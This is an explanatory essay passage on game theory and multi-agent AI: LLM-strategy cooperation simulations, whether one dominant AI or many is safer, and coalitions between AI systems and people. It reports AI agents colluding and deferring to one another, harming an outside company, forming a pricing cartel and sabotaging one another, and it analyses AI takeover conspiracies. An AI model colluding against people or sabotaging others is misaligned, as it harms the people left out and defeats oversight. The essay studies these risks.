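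The programs played three games of 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, the software doubled contributions and divided them equally among all players. In the collective-risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half of the group contributed. In the common-pool game, players harvested a resource that could regrow. A player could see how many others had cooperated in the last round but not which ones.

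The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of a user who had earned more. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with users playing in groups of either 4 or 64. In the table, 0% is the lowest total payoff a group could have earned and 100% is the highest.

| Game | Payoff, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
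|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Selfish strategies dominated in the groups of 64, and the results were poor in every game. Willis and colleagues think small groups did better in the public goods and common-pool games because some consisted entirely of collective users, who earned enough for others to copy them. If half of all users are collective, on average one in 16 randomly formed groups of four has only collective members. This practically never happens with groups of 64.

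As the group grows, the incentives in the public goods game change less than the results. If the game continued with probability w after each round, and everyone stopped contributing after one defection, cooperation could be sustained when w was at least (n − 2)/(2n − 2), which is 0.33 for four players and 0.49 for 64. This threshold stays below 0.5 however large the group becomes, because a defector keeps only its own contribution, whereas a seller that undercuts a cartel takes the whole market. So in principle, a large group could sustain contributions about as easily as two sellers could sustain high prices. In practice, a single selfish member among 64 would end cooperation for everyone, and tolerating a few such members would give others a reason to defect too.

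The models also differed when Willis and colleagues tested each one against itself. In the public goods game, groups of Gemini strategies earned a good payoff even when all were selfish, because Gemini's selfish strategies often contributed. The payoff of Claude and GPT groups dropped sharply when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%. But in the common-pool game, 64 Gemini strategies achieved only 50% even when all were collective.

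These were small models that did little reasoning before they wrote their strategies, and users in the simulation cared only about payoffs. The size of the effects also depended on how strongly users favored successful strategies, although larger groups remained riskier. Most importantly, the agents could not send messages, make contracts or build individual reputations. In Tewolde and colleagues' much smaller groups, the same kind of selection led to nearly full cooperation once contracts or mediators were available. Willis and colleagues call for tests of whether these would work for 64 agents.

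### One dominant AI system or many

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem* that if AI systems become much more capable than people, people would probably be safer with many systems of roughly equal power than with one dominant system. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, which here means sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned, but if a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be.

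The strength of this argument depends on how many aligned systems it takes to protect people. Suppose there are 20 systems, and each independently has a 10% chance of being aligned.

| Aligned systems needed | Chance of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

Having 20 systems is better than relying on one if four aligned systems are enough, but worse if it takes five. If a majority had to be aligned, people would have almost no chance. This also assumes that each system's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. Twenty copies of one model would probably all be aligned or all be misaligned, so the chance would be about 10%, the same as for a single system. Systems from different companies are safer in this respect, though less so if the companies use similar training methods.

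By the same arithmetic, having more systems increases the risk to people when a single misaligned one can cause a disaster. If each system has a 90% chance of being aligned, there is still an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 isn't. The danger then depends on whether the others can contain it. Human societies survive having some criminals because most people cooperate to restrain them, but they might not survive one criminal with a sufficiently destructive weapon.

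*Multipolar AI is Underrated* accepts that a world with many powerful AI systems has this problem, along with repeated takeover attempts and a risk that everyone gets stuck in arrangements that serve nobody, but it argues that people have paid too little attention to the dangers of having only one. A single organization in control could impose its values permanently, and ruthless people would compete to lead it. Any serious flaw would affect everything at once, and fewer outsiders would be looking for flaws or signs that the AI was deceiving its makers. Even trying to create a single dominant system could start a war, because rivals might strike first to stop it.

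The essay weakens the common assumption that central control is the cautious choice. It doesn't claim that many systems would definitely be safer, and its list of dangers can't show that they would be without an estimate of how likely each danger is. It also proposes ways to reduce the dangers of having many systems, such as personal AI agents that find and negotiate deals for their users, and computer systems that give each component only the access it needs.

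Having many systems also gives developers more chances to learn. A mistake in the values of the first very powerful system may be permanent if that system becomes dominant, but if it has many rivals, people can study what went wrong and build the next one differently. Companies in a race also have less reason to neglect safety, because by arriving a few months late they would lose some customers rather than all influence over the future.

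Competition could undo this advantage by favoring systems that do less for people. Suppose two groups of AI systems start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 50% a year, while the other spends a tenth of what it produces on people and grows by 45%. After 50 years, the second group's share of the total falls from half to about 16%. People would still receive far more than at the start, so a smaller share needn't hurt them by itself. It becomes dangerous if the faster-growing group can outbid the other for land and energy, or take them by force.

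Willis and colleagues' simulation offers some support for this worry, since copying successful users eliminated most of the collective strategies in large groups. But their agents faced no laws and could not make agreements, so the result describes unrestrained competition.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein regard lasting conflict as the main danger of having many AI systems, because people could be casualties even if many of the systems were on their side. They think people are safer with many systems if such conflict is rare. Equal power doesn't guarantee that it will be rare, because near-equals may also fight when one is about to grow stronger or can gain by striking first.

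### Would AI systems ally with people or against them?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue that people could join a coalition, as small states do, even if most AI systems weren't aligned. The majority game shows when this would work. Suppose two AI systems each control 45% of the resources and people control 10%, and any group with more than half can decide what happens. Each AI system needs a partner, and people are just as useful to it as the other system. If one system controls 60% instead, it can decide alone, and people's support is of no use to either system.

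But the two AI systems can also ally with each other and leave people out. They don't need to share any goals, just as A and B in the majority game can split the $300 however much they dislike each other. Rival colonial powers, often bitter enemies, made agreements to divide territory at the expense of the people who lived there.

Communication may decide which alliance forms. A better offer can break any alliance, so an agent that can make and answer offers quickly has an advantage over slower ones. AI systems already have this advantage over people. Two of them might exchange thousands of proposals in the time people take to discuss one, and could top whatever people offered. They may one day also be able to check promises by inspecting each other's code, an assurance that people couldn't offer in return.

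The evidence on how AI agents treat one another is mixed. Anderson describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately helped and deferred to one another, and harmed an outside company, Hugging Face. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game formed a cartel with almost no encouragement. But three copies of one Claude model sabotaged one another when their tasks conflicted, so AI agents are not automatically allies, even when they are copies of the same model.

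People could try to exploit such divisions by rewarding any system that exposes a plot. Suppose n systems would share a gain of G equally if they took control. A system that cares only about its own gain will inform on the others if the reward is worth more than its share, G/n. With two conspirators, the reward has to exceed half of G, but with 20 only a twentieth. This conspiracy is therefore harder to sustain with more members, for much the same reason that a cartel is.

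Similarity can remove that protection here too. If the 20 systems are copies that expect to make the same choice, each may conclude that either all of them will inform or none will, and keep quiet. Systems built by different companies would be more likely to inform. Even then, the informer has to believe that people can stop the plot and will still give it the reward once they no longer need its help.
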